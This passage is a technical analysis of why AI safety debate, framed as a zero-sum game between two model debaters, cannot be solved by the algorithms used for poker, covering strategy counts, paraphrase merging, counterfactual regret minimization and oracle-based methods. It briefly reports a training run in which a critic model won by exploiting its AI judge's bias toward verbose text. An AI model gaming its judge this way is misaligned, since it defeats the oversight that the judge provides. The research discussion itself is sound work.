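Writing the debate as a matrix makes matters worse, and how much worse depends on what the debaters hear. If each makes a single sealed statement, a pure strategy is a statement, so N = V^m, or about 10^705. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) models language games this way. In its example, a player's actions are all the sentences of a certain length, which may be in the hundreds or thousands, and N is two to the power of that length.

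Such an N is too large for any algorithm that goes through the strategies one by one, but its logarithm is small. A number below 10^705 fits into about 300 bytes, so a computer can store a statement's position in the list of all statements. Chen and colleagues therefore look for algorithms in which the amount of computation depends on log N. Hazan, who worked on the paper, describes the gain as going from 2^1000 to 1,000.

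This gain depends on the debaters not hearing each other. Suppose that Alice makes one statement and Bob replies to it. His pure strategy must name a reply to every statement she could make, so he has

N = (V^m)^(V^m) ≈ 10^(5 × 10^707)

pure strategies. The logarithm of N is now itself about 5 × 10^707, and Bob could not write down even one of his plans. In the debate of six statements, the logarithm of his N is about 10^3527. The reduced strategic form only lowers this to about 10^2117.

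N is therefore doubly exponential in the length of a debate with visible turns, and log N is still exponential. An algorithm that is efficient in log N may be usable when each side submits one statement, but its guarantee is useless for the matrix of a debate in which the sides respond to each other. The debates in the experiments of Chen and colleagues went beyond the one-statement case. They ran for up to five rounds, and the judge could give the debaters feedback between rounds, so a complete plan has to cover every possible earlier exchange, including everything the judge might have said.

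### Leaving out the gibberish

Almost all of the 10^4229 transcripts are gibberish that no debater would produce. If a solver ignored them and considered only ten sensible tokens at each position instead of all 50,000, there would still be 10^900 transcripts.

Ten choices per token may be too many. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many tokens a language model effectively chooses between as it writes. Their branching factor B is the exponential of the model's average entropy per token, so a model that always chose between two equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 2. Over n tokens, the model spreads most of its probability over something like B^n texts. On science and mathematics exam questions, the Llama-based models they tested had branching factors between 1.23 and 1.35. In a separate test on creative stories, training on human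 preferences lowered one model's branching factor to about 2.2.

| Choices per token | Transcripts of 900 tokens | Tokens before the tree exceeds 10^15 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (the whole vocabulary) | 10^4229 | 3 |
| 10 | 10^900 | 15 |
| 2.17 (stories) | 10^303 | 44 |
| 1.23 (exam questions) | 10^81 | 166 |

Even with a branching factor of 1.23, the debate has about as many possible transcripts as the universe has atoms, and 1.23 is probably too low for a debate. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually falls as a model continues its own text, but jumps when something unexpected interrupts. Random tokens had this effect, as did a message that part of the model's plan had failed, although the effect was smaller in the most heavily trained models. In a debate, half of the transcript comes from an opponent who benefits from saying what the other side did not expect.

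A more basic difficulty is that the branching factor describes what a model tends to say, while an equilibrium strategy has to work against anything the opponent could say. Suppose a solver works out the best replies only to Bob's likely statements. Alice then has no prepared answer to an unlikely one, and if Bob trains against her, he has an incentive to look for one. Any shortcut that solves the debate on a short list of candidate arguments has the same problem.

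### Merging paraphrases

Many different statements make the same point, so paraphrases could be merged. Hazan raises this and replies that the game remains exponentially large. He is right that the growth stays exponential, but merging could make the tree much smaller. If only a thousand distinct points were available at each turn, a debate of six statements would have 1,000^6 = 10^18 transcripts, which is close to the size of a poker game that computers can handle. With a million points per turn, it would have 10^36.

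The solver can merge two statements only if the judge treats them at least approximately alike. Suppose rewriting every statement in a transcript in a standard form never changes Alice's chance of winning by more than δ. Then the merged game's value is within δ of the original's, because changing every payoff by at most δ changes what a player can guarantee by at most δ. Alice can use the merged game's solution in the real debate. She works out which point Bob is making, follows the solution in answering it, and does at most 2δ worse than the best she could guarantee.

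The condition has to hold for every wording, including those a debater finds by searching for exceptions. The evidence on AI judges suggests that it would fail. Khan and colleagues found that judges were strongly biased towards longer statements and towards debaters in a particular position, so they limited the word count and had every transcript judged a second time with the debaters' order reversed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds self-enhancement bias, a tendency of language models to prefer their own writing. In early training runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues saw the critic's statements grow much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured verbose text. A solver that had merged long and short versions of the same criticism would have missed this winning strategy.

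Merging is useful in poker, and safer there than in text debates. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) counts the states of the two-player games in an annual computer poker competition. In limit Texas hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet, merging hands that differ only by swapped suits reduces the number of information sets from 3.2 × 10^14 to 1.4 × 10^13. The rules guarantee that this loses nothing, because they treat all suits alike.

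In the no-limit version, players may bet almost any whole number of dollars. In 2009 each player started with $400, and the larger of the two compulsory opening bets was $2. In 2010 the competitors changed these amounts to $20,000 and $100. Players still started with 200 times the larger compulsory bet, but they had far more bet sizes to choose from, so the game grew from 1.4 × 10^51 states to 6.3 × 10^164. Johanson doubts that a player with $20,000 gains much from distinguishing a bet of $99 from one of $101, and researchers merge similar bets for this reason. Merging only approximates the game, but it is clear which bets are similar because their sizes lie on a scale. Wording has no such scale, and adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a statement.

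### Positions that recur in chess and Go but not in debate

Board games allow another kind of merging, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. If Black and White have each placed ten stones on a Go board without any captures, they could have placed them in up to 10! × 10! orders, about 1.3 × 10^13. A solver needs to analyse the resulting position only once, because what happens next depends almost entirely on the stones on the board. The history matters slightly, since Go and chess both have rules about repeated positions. Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, so there are at most 3^361 positions, or about 10^172, far fewer than the number of possible games.

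This saving is not possible in a debate when the judge reads the whole transcript. If Alice admits in her first statement that Alaska is cold, and the debaters then discuss passports for four statements, the judge can still see the admission at the end. Two debates that reach the same question by different routes can have different winners, so the position in a debate is the entire transcript so far. Even the same arguments in a different order may get a different verdict, as the position bias in Khan and colleagues' experiments shows.

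| Game | What the number counts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Limit hold'em, two players | sequences of cards and bets | 3.2 × 10^17 |
| Chess | positions | 10^47 |
| No-limit hold'em, from 2010 | sequences of cards and bets | 6.3 × 10^164 |
| Go | positions, upper bound | 10^172 |
| Debate, 900 tokens, ten choices per token | transcripts | 10^900 |
| Debate, 900 tokens, full vocabulary | transcripts | 10^4229 |

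The poker figures are Johanson's, and he quotes the chess figure from Wikipedia. He calculates that a standard learning algorithm would need 523 terabytes of memory to solve limit hold'em and about 10^138 yottabytes (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes) to solve the no-limit game. Yet computers play both no-limit hold'em and Go better than professionals. The size of a debate tree therefore rules out solving the debate by going through the tree, but it does not show that strong play is impossible.

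Under a different protocol, positions can recur. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about how many primes lie below a limit such as 1,024. Alice states the total (the true count is 172) and how many of these primes are below 512. Bob picks the half in which he believes her count is wrong, and she divides that half in the same way. After ten rounds a single number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

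If Alice may only make claims that add up and never exceed the number of candidates, the tree still has about 3.4 × 10^17 leaves, slightly more than the number of states in limit hold'em. But the verdict depends only on the last number and on what Alice claims about it. The only things that matter are the current range and the number of primes she says it contains at each of her turns, and her claims about the two halves at each of Bob's. Merging all transcripts that agree on these details reduces the game to about 550,000 positions, and a laptop can solve it by backward induction almost instantly.

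The merged game still grows exponentially with the number of digits. For a limit of 100 digits, it has about 10^200 positions. A debate in English has a further problem, because the question it narrows down to is itself a text. If the judge saw only a final sub-question of 150 tokens, there would be up to 10^705 possible sub-questions, which is 10^3524 times fewer than the number of full transcripts but still far too many to list. The judge also could no longer catch a debater in a contradiction, since ordinary language has no equivalent of the simple addition that ensures each of Alice's claims in the prime debate fits the one before.

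## Learning algorithms that replace the linear program

A linear program has to contain the whole game before a solver can start. A learning algorithm instead plays the game against itself many times and adjusts both strategies after each round. Poker researchers turned to these algorithms when their games became too large for linear programming, and Chen and colleagues hope to adapt them to debate. The total work is the number of rounds multiplied by the work in each round. A debate of sealed statements needs surprisingly few rounds, but the work in each one is infeasible.

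### Regret and multiplicative weights

Take the debate in which Alice recommends Alaska or Bali while Bob, at the same moment, objects to the cold or brings up the passport. Suppose they repeat it for T rounds, with Alice using the mixed strategy P_t in round t and Bob using Q_t. Alice's average regret is

max over i of (1/T) Σ M(i, Q_t) − (1/T) Σ M(P_t, Q_t), with both sums over all rounds t.

Her average regret is how much more she would have won per round with the best single recommendation in hindsight. If she always said Alaska and Bob always objected to the cold, she won each round with probability 0.4. Bali would have won every round, so her average regret is 0.6. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on, whatever the opponent does.

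Multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge, is the standard example. Alice gives each pure strategy i a weight w(i), initially 1, and plays it with probability w(i) divided by the sum of all weights. After each round she updates every weight:

w(i) ← w(i) × exp(η M(i, Q_t)).

The learning rate η sets how fast Alice reacts. Bob wants her payoff to be low, so he multiplies the weight of each column j by exp(−η M(P_t, j)).

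With η = 1, the holiday debate begins at even odds. Alaska would bring Alice 0.7 against Bob's first mixture and Bali 0.5, so in the second round she says Alaska with probability 0.55. Continuing the calculation gives these probabilities:

| Round | Alice says "Alaska" | Bob says "too cold" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 15 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
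| Average of the 20 rounds | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Equilibrium | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The strategies circle around the equilibrium without settling. Once Alice says Alaska more than 5/8 of the time, Bob gains by objecting to the cold, which eventually makes Bali attractive, and the cycle repeats. The average strategies are much better than the strategies of any late round. An opponent who knows Alice's average strategy can hold her to 0.58, which is 0.04 below the value of the game, but he can hold her to 0.27 if she plays her strategy from round 20.

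### Why average play approaches equilibrium

Suppose both debaters end with average regret of at most ε, and let u be Alice's average payoff over the T rounds. Write P̄ and Q̄ for the averages of their strategies. Alice's regret bound implies that no row would have earned her more than u + ε per round. A row's average payoff against Bob's successive strategies equals its payoff against their average, so

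M(i, Q̄) ≤ u + ε for every row i.

By the same reasoning, Bob's regret bound gives

M(P̄, j) ≥ u − ε for every column j.

So P̄ guarantees Alice at least u − ε, and Q̄ holds her to at most u + ε. The value of the game lies between these numbers, and neither debater can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the pair. *A Unified View of Large-scale Zero-sum Equilibrium Computation* (Waugh and Bagnell, 2018) gives essentially this proof. The proof requires a zero-sum game because the same u must appear in both inequalities, which happens only if every gain for Alice is an equal loss for Bob. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the argument also proves von Neumann's minimax theorem without linear programming duality.

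The guarantee covers the average strategy, so it does not apply when a developer trains two debaters against each other and keeps only the final pair, as round 20 of the holiday debate illustrates.

### The number of rounds and the cost of each

If no payoff exceeds L in absolute value, Hedge with a suitable learning rate has total regret of at most

L √(2T ln N)

after T rounds. Winning probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting a half from each changes neither the weights' proportions nor the regret, so L can be 1/2. The average regret is then at most √(ln N / 2T), and the number of rounds needed for an average regret of ε is of the order of (ln N)/ε².

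The logarithm makes this number manageable. If each debater makes a single sealed statement of 150 tokens, N is about 10^705, but ln N is only about 1,620. For ε = 0.1, (ln N)/ε² is about 162,000 rounds. The bound then limits each debater's average regret to 0.07, so neither could gain more than 0.14 by deviating from the pair of average strategies.

But each round updates 10^705 weights. If the atoms in the observable universe shared them equally, each atom would store about 10^625. Updating a weight exactly also requires the statement's average payoff against the opponent's whole mixture, which is a sum of 10^705 terms. The debaters can avoid that sum if each draws one statement per round and scores all their alternatives against the opponent's draw. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, give a total time of about N/ε², up to logarithmic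 factors. That is far less than the N² entries of the payoff matrix, and they note that no method limited to looking up individual payoffs can do fundamentally better.

Alice doesn't have to store the weights, because a statement's weight depends only on how it would have fared against the statements Bob has drawn so far. Given a list of those, she can compute the weight of any statement with at most 162,000 calls to the judge. The hard part is drawing a statement with probability proportional to its weight, because the good ones may be a tiny fraction of 10^705 candidates and the algorithm gives her no way to locate them. Fortnow and colleagues used an NP oracle for this step.

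### Short equilibria that are hard to find

An optimal mixed strategy may put some probability on every possible statement. In 1994, Ingo Althöfer and, independently, Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved that a short list is nearly as good. If the opponent has N pure strategies and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a player can come within ε of the value by choosing uniformly from a list of

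k ≥ (ln N) / 2ε²

pure strategies, possibly with repetitions.

To prove this, we draw k statements independently from Alice's optimal mixed strategy. Against any one statement of Bob's, her average payoff over the list has an expected value of at least v, the value of the game. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this average falls below v by ε or more is at most exp(−2kε²), which is less than 1/N when k exceeds (ln N)/(2ε²). Bob has N statements, so the expected number against which the list falls short by ε or more is below one. Some list must therefore come within ε of v, or exceed it, against every statement Bob has.

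For the sealed debate with ε = 0.1, the list has about 81,000 statements, or about 12 million tokens. Storing it takes 24 megabytes if each token uses as few bits as possible. In some games, a much shorter list would not be enough. *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues, 2026) cites a lower bound by Klein and Young that matches the theorem up to a constant factor.

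Soleymani and colleagues ask whether coordination could shorten the description. Suppose an organiser draws a pair of statements from a public list and privately tells each debater which one to use. The list is an approximate correlated equilibrium if neither debater can gain more than ε by replacing the recommended statements with others. Pairing every entry of Alice's short list with every entry of Bob's always produces such a list, here with about 6.6 billion pairs. Soleymani and colleagues prove that for some zero-sum games no such list can be shorter by more than a constant factor, so coordination does not help in the worst case.

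Alice still has to find her 81,000 statements. The proof draws them from an optimal strategy, which is what she is trying to find. Lipton and Young mention later greedy algorithms that construct such lists, but these take the payoff matrix as input. Checking a proposed list is also hard, because it means ruling out all of Bob's 10^705 replies. An approximate equilibrium can therefore be small enough to fit on a memory stick even though nobody knows how to compute or recognise it.

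When statements are visible, the theorem loses even this limited use. Suppose Alice makes one statement and Bob replies after hearing it. Bob has so many complete plans that ln N is about 10^708, and the theorem guarantees Alice a list of about 6 × 10^709 statements. This is useless to her because she has only 10^705 to choose from. Alice has far fewer pure strategies than Bob, so 81,000 plans are enough for him, and backward induction shows that one is enough. But the theorem limits only the number of plans on the list, and even one plan is too long to write down.

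The debaters could choose among programs instead of plans, as Lipton and Young do in their applications to complexity theory. There are at most 2^s programs of s bits, so ln N is at most 0.69s, however many turns the debate has. A neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters takes 16 billion bits. If both debaters must choose such networks, an approximate equilibrium exists in which each mixes at most about 550 billion of them. The equilibrium's guarantee would also hold only against opponents of that size.

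### Counterfactual regret minimization

For games with many turns, poker researchers use counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, which never lists complete plans. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced it in 2007 in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. CFR runs a small learning algorithm at every information set, and each chooses only among the options available there.

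CFR compares the options at an information set by computing the player's expected payoff from each and weighting it by the probability that the opponent and chance make the moves needed to reach that set. The weight leaves out the player's own probability of reaching it. If that were included, Alice would stop learning good replies in positions that her current strategy avoids, and might never discover that a different opening was worthwhile.

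The two-word debate illustrates one round of this. Suppose both debaters start by choosing every word with equal probability. After the openings "glaciers" and "beaches", Alice's reply "passport" wins with probability 0.95 against Bob's random answers, and "crowds" wins with probability 0.7, so her current mixture wins with probability 0.825. Bob opens with "beaches" half the time, so her counterfactual regret is ½ × (0.95 − 0.825) = 0.0625 for "passport" and −0.0625 for "crowds".

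CFR adds these numbers to running totals and then applies regret matching, which picks each option with a positive total in proportion to that total, or picks all options with equal probability if no total is positive. In the second round Alice therefore always says "passport" here. The same calculation at her other three reply sets leads her to answer "beaches" with "passport" and "temples" with "crowds", as in the equilibrium. Her opening takes longer to reach equilibrium. After one round she always opens with "glaciers", which the equilibrium uses only a third of the time, and she moves back only as Bob adjusts his strategy.

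Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its information sets. Small local regrets therefore imply small overall regret, and the average strategies approach an equilibrium as before. Their bound on a player's average regret after T rounds is

Δ |I| √|A| / √T,

where Δ is the range of the payoffs, |I| the number of the player's information sets and |A| the largest number of options at any of them. Taking Δ as 1, Alice's five information sets with two options each need at most 5² × 2 / 0.1² = 5,000 rounds to bring her regret down to 0.1. Bob has nine information sets and needs at most 16,200.

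In each round, the solver passes through the tree once, working down from the root to compute how likely play is to reach each node, then back up from the leaves to compute what each option is worth. It can generate the tree from the rules as it goes, so it needs to store only a few numbers for each option at each information set and nothing for individual leaves.

In poker this saves a great deal, because a player's information set contains a separate node for each hand the opponent might hold. In a debate with visible statements it saves almost nothing, because every finished transcript ends its own sequence. One pass through the debate of six statements requires reading 10^4229 verdicts, and under the bound above, Bob's regret could take about 10^7755 passes to fall to 0.1. The bound is pessimistic, and Zinkevich and colleagues prove a much tighter one for poker, but a tighter bound would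 not help here because even a single pass is impossible.

CFR removes one layer of the problem, because Bob's doubly exponential number of plans no longer matters. Multiplicative weights can avoid that layer too. *Block-Coordinate Methods and Restarting for Solving Extensive-Form Games* (Chakrabarti, Diakonikolas and Kroer, 2023) describes earlier work that simulates the weights of all complete plans in time linear in the size of the player's own decision problem. It also discusses gradient methods that need on the order of 1/ε rounds, compared with 1/ε² for CFR. In practice variants of CFR are usually faster, though the paper's own method beats one of the best variants on some games. These improvements reduce the number of rounds or the work per node, but most of the methods still traverse the entire tree before each update.

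### What sampling saves

A solver can also explore only part of the tree in each round. In their first experiments with limit hold'em, Zinkevich and colleagues merged similar hands until the game had 1.65 × 10^12 states, then drew the cards at random in each round, so that only 18,496 states remained reachable. Two billion rounds took less than 14 days on four processors and visited about as many states as 22 full passes through the tree. A best-responding opponent within the simplified game could then win only a tiny amount.

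Each round took less time, but the program still kept regrets for each of the 57 million information sets, and it needed more rounds because each round gave less information. Later methods, collectively called Monte Carlo CFR, sample the players' moves as well. The makers of the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus used these methods to compute initial strategies for games too large to traverse.

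*Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) proves a guarantee for these methods, in which the solver replaces the exact value of each option with an estimate that is correct on average. With high probability, the additional average regret is at most proportional to the size of the largest possible estimate, divided by √T.

In a debate, the solver would do the least work per round by playing one transcript and asking for one verdict. To keep the estimate correct on average, it has to divide the verdict by the probability of picking that transcript. If it picks uniformly among 10^4229 transcripts, an estimate can be as large as 10^4229, and the guarantee becomes useful only after more than 10^8458 rounds. Sampling likely transcripts more often makes their estimates smaller but makes the estimates for unlikely ones even larger.

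A table of regrets also has only zeros for positions that no sample has reached, so regret matching chooses among the options there at random. In limit hold'em, a long enough run visits every information set many times. In a debate, almost any new sentence from Bob leads to an information set that the solver has never visited, where Alice would output 150 random tokens. To do better, she must generalize from similar transcripts, for example with a neural network, and the guarantees for tabular CFR do not cover the network's errors.

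### The largest games solved

The biggest success of CFR is the solution of two-player limit hold'em. In 1997, Koller and Pfeffer thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) solved this version in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*. It has 3.19 × 10^14 information sets, or 1.38 × 10^13 once equivalent hands are merged. Storing a strategy and the regrets would have taken 262 terabytes, but with compression the final run used 10.9 terabytes of disk space.

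The computation used CFR+, a variant by Oskari Tammelin that resets negative regret totals to zero after each pass through the game, so the algorithm can return to an option that has done badly for a long time as soon as it becomes useful. A cluster of 200 computers with 4,800 processor cores made 1,579 passes. Each took about an hour, and the whole computation took 68.5 days, equivalent to 900 years on a single core.

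The resulting strategy's exploitability, the amount by which a best-responding opponent can beat the game's value, is 0.986 thousandths of the larger compulsory bet per hand. This is just under the one thousandth that Bowling and colleagues chose as their threshold for calling the game "essentially" solved. Someone who played the perfect counter-strategy for 12 hours a day over 70 years, at 200 hands an hour, would still have a one-in-twenty chance of not coming out ahead.

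| Year | Game | Method | Information sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Rhode Island hold'em, a small research game | linear program in sequence form | 3.9 × 10^6 |
| 2007 | Simplified limit hold'em | CFR with sampled cards | 5.7 × 10^7 |
| 2012 | Simplified limit hold'em | CFR | 3.8 × 10^10 |
| 2015 | Limit hold'em | CFR+ | 1.4 × 10^13 |

The largest solved game grew by a factor of about 3.5 million in ten years. Each additional token multiplies the size of a debate tree by 50,000, so at that rate the longest solvable debate would grow by one token about every seven years.

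*GPU-CFR* (Li and Huang, 2026) still cites the 2015 result as the landmark for tabular CFR, and it makes the passes much faster. Its program prepares a fixed sequence of operations for a given game and runs each round on a graphics processor 30 to 80 times as fast as the best earlier program for such hardware. The games in the main test have up to 275,983 information sets. On the largest tree, a poker subgame with 433,610 states, the program used about 570 bytes per node. At that rate, a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold about 140 million nodes, which is enough for a debate of one token. A debate of two tokens would need 1.4 terabytes.

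For larger games, researchers mostly aim for strong play rather than a full solution. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) groups similar private hands and solves the resulting smaller game. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) builds the game tree only to a certain depth and uses a neural network to estimate the values beyond it. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reflects the distinction between strong play and a full solution when it calls limit hold'em solved but describes Ataraxos, a program for the board game Stratego, only as vastly superhuman.

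A debate of 30 tokens, about one short sentence from each side, has 10^141 possible transcripts with the full vocabulary. Even with only ten sensible choices per token it has 10^30, and one pass would take about 370 million years at the speed of the hold'em cluster. With 2.17 choices per token, the figure from Yang and colleagues' test on stories, the tree would shrink to 12 billion transcripts. That is small enough to process easily, but Bob could leave that tree by using a single unusual word.

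The comparison with poker also makes debate look easier to solve than it is. The rules of hold'em determine every payoff from the cards and bets, and Bowling and colleagues used regularities in these payoffs to measure how exploitable their strategy was. In debate, a judge has to read each transcript separately. Even if a model could judge a transcript in a millisecond, 4,800 processors would take about 2,100 years to judge as many transcripts as limit hold'em has states.

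## What a solver gains by asking for best responses

When each side submits one sealed statement of 150 tokens, multiplicative weights needs only about 162,000 rounds, but each round involves 10^705 weights. A solver could avoid that work if something else did the searching. Computer scientists study this idea by treating the payoff matrix as a black box. The solver cannot read the matrix or look inside the judge. It can only put questions to an oracle, which answers each one in a single step. The total time depends on which questions the oracle accepts:

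| Question | Order of the time needed | Sealed debate, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wins with this pair of statements? | N/ε² | 10^707 |
| Which statement does best against this list? | √N/ε² | 10^354 |
| Which does best once every payoff has random noise added to it? | (ln N)/ε² | 162,000 |

The figures leave out constants and, in the first two rows, logarithmic factors. The last row counts rounds with one question each. It does not solve the problem, because it counts a search through 10^705 noisy payoffs as one step.

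### Asking for single verdicts

Suppose Alice may have one hidden statement that beats everything Bob can say, and all her other statements lose to everything he can say. The value of the game is 1 if the hidden statement exists and 0 if it doesn't. A verdict on one of Alice's statements shows whether it is the winner but reveals almost nothing about the others. After trying q of Alice's N statements, the solver has found the winner with probability q/N, so a one-in-a-million chance of finding it takes about 10^699 questions.

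Hazan and Koren call it folklore that a solver limited to single verdicts needs time of order N. They credit Grigoriadis and Khachiyan (1995) with the first method that solves a zero-sum game without reading all N² entries of the matrix. Its running time matches the bound up to logarithmic factors, so a solver with this kind of access can't do much better.

The bound doesn't depend on unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP. But like the hardness results for circuit games, it concerns the worst case, which here is a judge whose verdict on a statement gives no information about its verdicts on paraphrases of that statement. Real judges are more predictable, and a developer whose judge is a neural network can also inspect the network.

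### Asking for the best reply

A best-response oracle takes a list of Bob's statements with their probabilities and returns Alice's best statement against that mixture. It would find the hidden winner on the first attempt.

But Alice can't simply play the best reply to everything Bob has said so far. Suppose Bob knows she does this in the simultaneous holiday debate. He can work out her next recommendation, so he objects to the cold when she is about to say Alaska and brings up the passport when she is about to say Bali. She wins with probability 0.4 when she recommends Alaska and never when she recommends Bali. In the long run, Bob objects to the cold in 5/8 of the rounds, and Alice wins a quarter of the debates. If she had recommended the same place every time, whether Alaska or Bali, she would have won 5/8 of them against the same objections. Her average regret is therefore 0.375, and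 it doesn't shrink as they play more rounds.

Hazan and Koren determine how much a best-response oracle can help a solver. Their Theorem 3 gives an algorithm that finds an ε-approximate equilibrium of any zero-sum game with payoffs between 0 and 1. It succeeds with high probability and takes time of order √N/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Theorem 4 shows that this is essentially the best possible. For any algorithm, even a randomised one, there is a game in which it needs about √N steps, again up to logarithmic factors, to come within 1/4 of the value with probability above 2/3.

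The algorithm keeps track of leaders, meaning statements that at some point had the best record so far. It begins by picking roughly √N statements at random. If we rank the leaders by the last round in which each led, latest first, this sample probably contains one of the top √N. Until that statement leads for the last time, Alice only has to do as well as the best statement in her sample. After that, at most √N leaders can still appear, and a second procedure learns to follow them as the oracle returns them.

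The proof of Theorem 4 uses a problem that David Aldous studied in 1983. There are N points, each with a height and a few neighbours, and every point except the summit has a higher neighbour. Alice and Bob each pick a point in secret. Alice wins if her point is at least as high as Bob's, except that if both pick the summit, she wins with probability 1/4 when its height is even and 3/4 when it is odd. Both players should pick the summit, so knowing the value of the game fairly precisely is enough to tell whether the summit's height is even or odd.

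In this game an oracle can answer correctly and still be nearly useless. Given a list of points, it returns the highest point among them and their neighbours. If the summit isn't on the list, that point is higher than everything on the list, so it is a best response. But the solver has moved only one step uphill, and the path to the summit may be extremely long and winding. A bound that Aldous proved and Scott Aaronson later sharpened shows that on some landscapes every method has to look at about √N points, up to logarithmic factors.

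For one statement of 150 tokens, √N is about 10^352. Since √(V^m) = V^(m/2), handling 150-token statements with the oracle is about as hard as handling 75-token statements with verdicts alone. Ignoring constants and the factor 1/ε², 10^15 steps are enough for six-token statements with the oracle and three-token statements without it.

Finding an equilibrium is harder than learning against a fixed distribution because Bob changes his distribution in response to Alice's replies. Hazan and Koren point out that the fixed case requires only about log N examples. If Bob always drew his statement from the same distribution, Alice could collect about 81,000 of his statements and ask the oracle for the best reply to that sample. With high probability, her reply's chance of winning would be within 0.2 of the best possible statement's.

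### Following the perturbed leader

The oracle in the landscape game can be unhelpful because many replies are equally good. Every point higher than Bob's beats him, and the oracle happens to return a neighboring one. If it instead returned a random winning reply, each answer would rule out, on average, half of the remaining higher points, and the solver would reach the summit after about 1,600 questions.

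Chen and colleagues, writing about debate, build this randomness into the oracle. Their smooth oracle adds a random number to the payoff of every statement and returns the statement with the highest total. With it they can use a method called follow the perturbed leader, which James Hannan proposed in 1957 and Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala made popular in 2005. For Alice it works as follows:

1. Draw a random number r(i) for each of her N statements.
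2. In the first round, play the statement with the largest r(i).
3. After each round, add Bob's latest statement to the list j₁, …, j_t.
4. In the next round, play the statement i that maximises r(i) + M(i, j₁) + … + M(i, j_t), then return to step 3.

The random numbers in step 1 come from an exponential distribution with mean 1/η, where η = √(ln N / T). In the sealed debate with T = 162,000, η is 0.1 and a typical random number is about 10. The largest of the 10^705 numbers is about 16,000. Alice has no evidence yet, so step 2 amounts to choosing a statement at random. Step 4 takes one call to the smooth oracle and needs only the list of Bob's statements.

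To see why her regret stays small, imagine that Alice could include Bob's next statement in her totals before choosing. She would then always play the leader that emerges at the end of the round, and one can show that her regret over the whole game would be at most the largest random number, about (ln N)/η. In reality she chooses one round too early. This costs her something only when Bob's statement changes the leader. A single round adds at most 1 to any total, and the noise spreads the totals so widely that the leader changes with probability at most about η. Her total regret is therefore at most about

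(ln N)/η + ηT = 2 √(T ln N).

For the sealed debate this gives an average regret of about 0.2, compared with 0.07 for Hedge, so the method needs about eight times as many rounds to reach the same guarantee. The extra rounds are a small burden compared with the 10^705 weight updates that the method replaces with one question.

Alice can reuse the same random numbers r in every round only if Bob's statements don't depend on hers. In self-play, they do. If he worked out r from her earlier statements, he could predict her next one and exploit her as in the holiday debate, so she should draw new random numbers each round.

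With new noise from a Gumbel distribution, a standard choice when taking maxima, the method turns into Hedge. Chen and colleagues use the fact that the statement with the highest noisy total is then statement i with probability

exp(η Σ M(i, j_s)) / Σ_k exp(η Σ M(k, j_s)), where the sums over s run over all past rounds.

These are exactly the probabilities that multiplicative weights assigns after the same statements by Bob. The smooth oracle thus draws a statement with probability proportional to its weight, the step for which Fortnow and colleagues needed an NP oracle.

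### Internal and external regret together

The regret considered so far, also called external regret, compares a player's results with those of one fixed statement. Internal regret asks how much better Alice would have done if, every time she said i, she had said k instead:

max over i and k of Σ P_t(i) [M(k, j_t) − M(i, j_t)], summed over all rounds t.

Players with low internal regret approach a correlated equilibrium even when their payoffs don't sum to zero. This would matter if, for example, two AI systems were partly cooperating to convince a third. Chen and colleagues note that low external regret is enough in an ordinary debate because the game is zero-sum.

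The main algorithm keeps both kinds of regret low by using a learner whose options are deviations. There are N² of the form "replace i with k" and N of the form "always say i". In each round, the algorithm asks the oracle S times, with new noise each time, which deviation would have helped most so far. It averages the answers into a mixture of deviations and plays a strategy that this mixture leaves unchanged. Suppose the mixture replaces Alaska with Bali with weight 0.6 and Bali with Alaska with weight 0.4. Alice then says Alaska with probability 0.4 and Bali with probability 0.6, so that equal probability moves each way. Since the mixture doesn't change her strategy, it cannot improve her result. For each deviation, her regret for not using it is therefore at most the learner's regret, which is small.

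Finding a fixed point, a strategy that the mixture of deviations leaves unchanged, is hard in general. Here the mixture contains at most S deviations involving at most 2S statements, so a linear program with about 2S variables is enough to find one. With probability at least 1 − δ, both kinds of regret over T rounds are of order √(T ln N).

This requires S = T ln(T/δ) oracle calls per round. With T = 162,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, this is about 2.7 million calls per round and more than 400 billion in total. Hazan said in his talk that the algorithm was not yet practical, though he expected its ideas to be useful.

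The result is also weaker than it may seem for games that are not zero-sum. The usual route to a correlated equilibrium needs low swap regret. Swap regret measures how much a player could have gained by applying a different replacement to each statement at once. Converting a bound on internal regret into one on swap regret can multiply it by N. Chen and colleagues reduce this factor to r when only r statements can earn much. This condition resembles the assumption that a debate depends on a short list of good arguments.

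### Where the difficulty went

These running times depend on the assumption, which Chen and colleagues state in an appendix, that a call to the oracle takes one unit of time. But a smooth oracle has to take the maximum of N sums, each with its own random number, and just writing down those random numbers would take 10^705 steps.

A program could avoid storing the random numbers by computing r(i) from the text of statement i when needed, for instance with a scrambling function. But finding the statement with the largest number would still be as hard as finding the hidden winner by asking for single verdicts, because independent noise has no pattern that a search could follow. Knowing what persuades the judge doesn't help with this part of the task.

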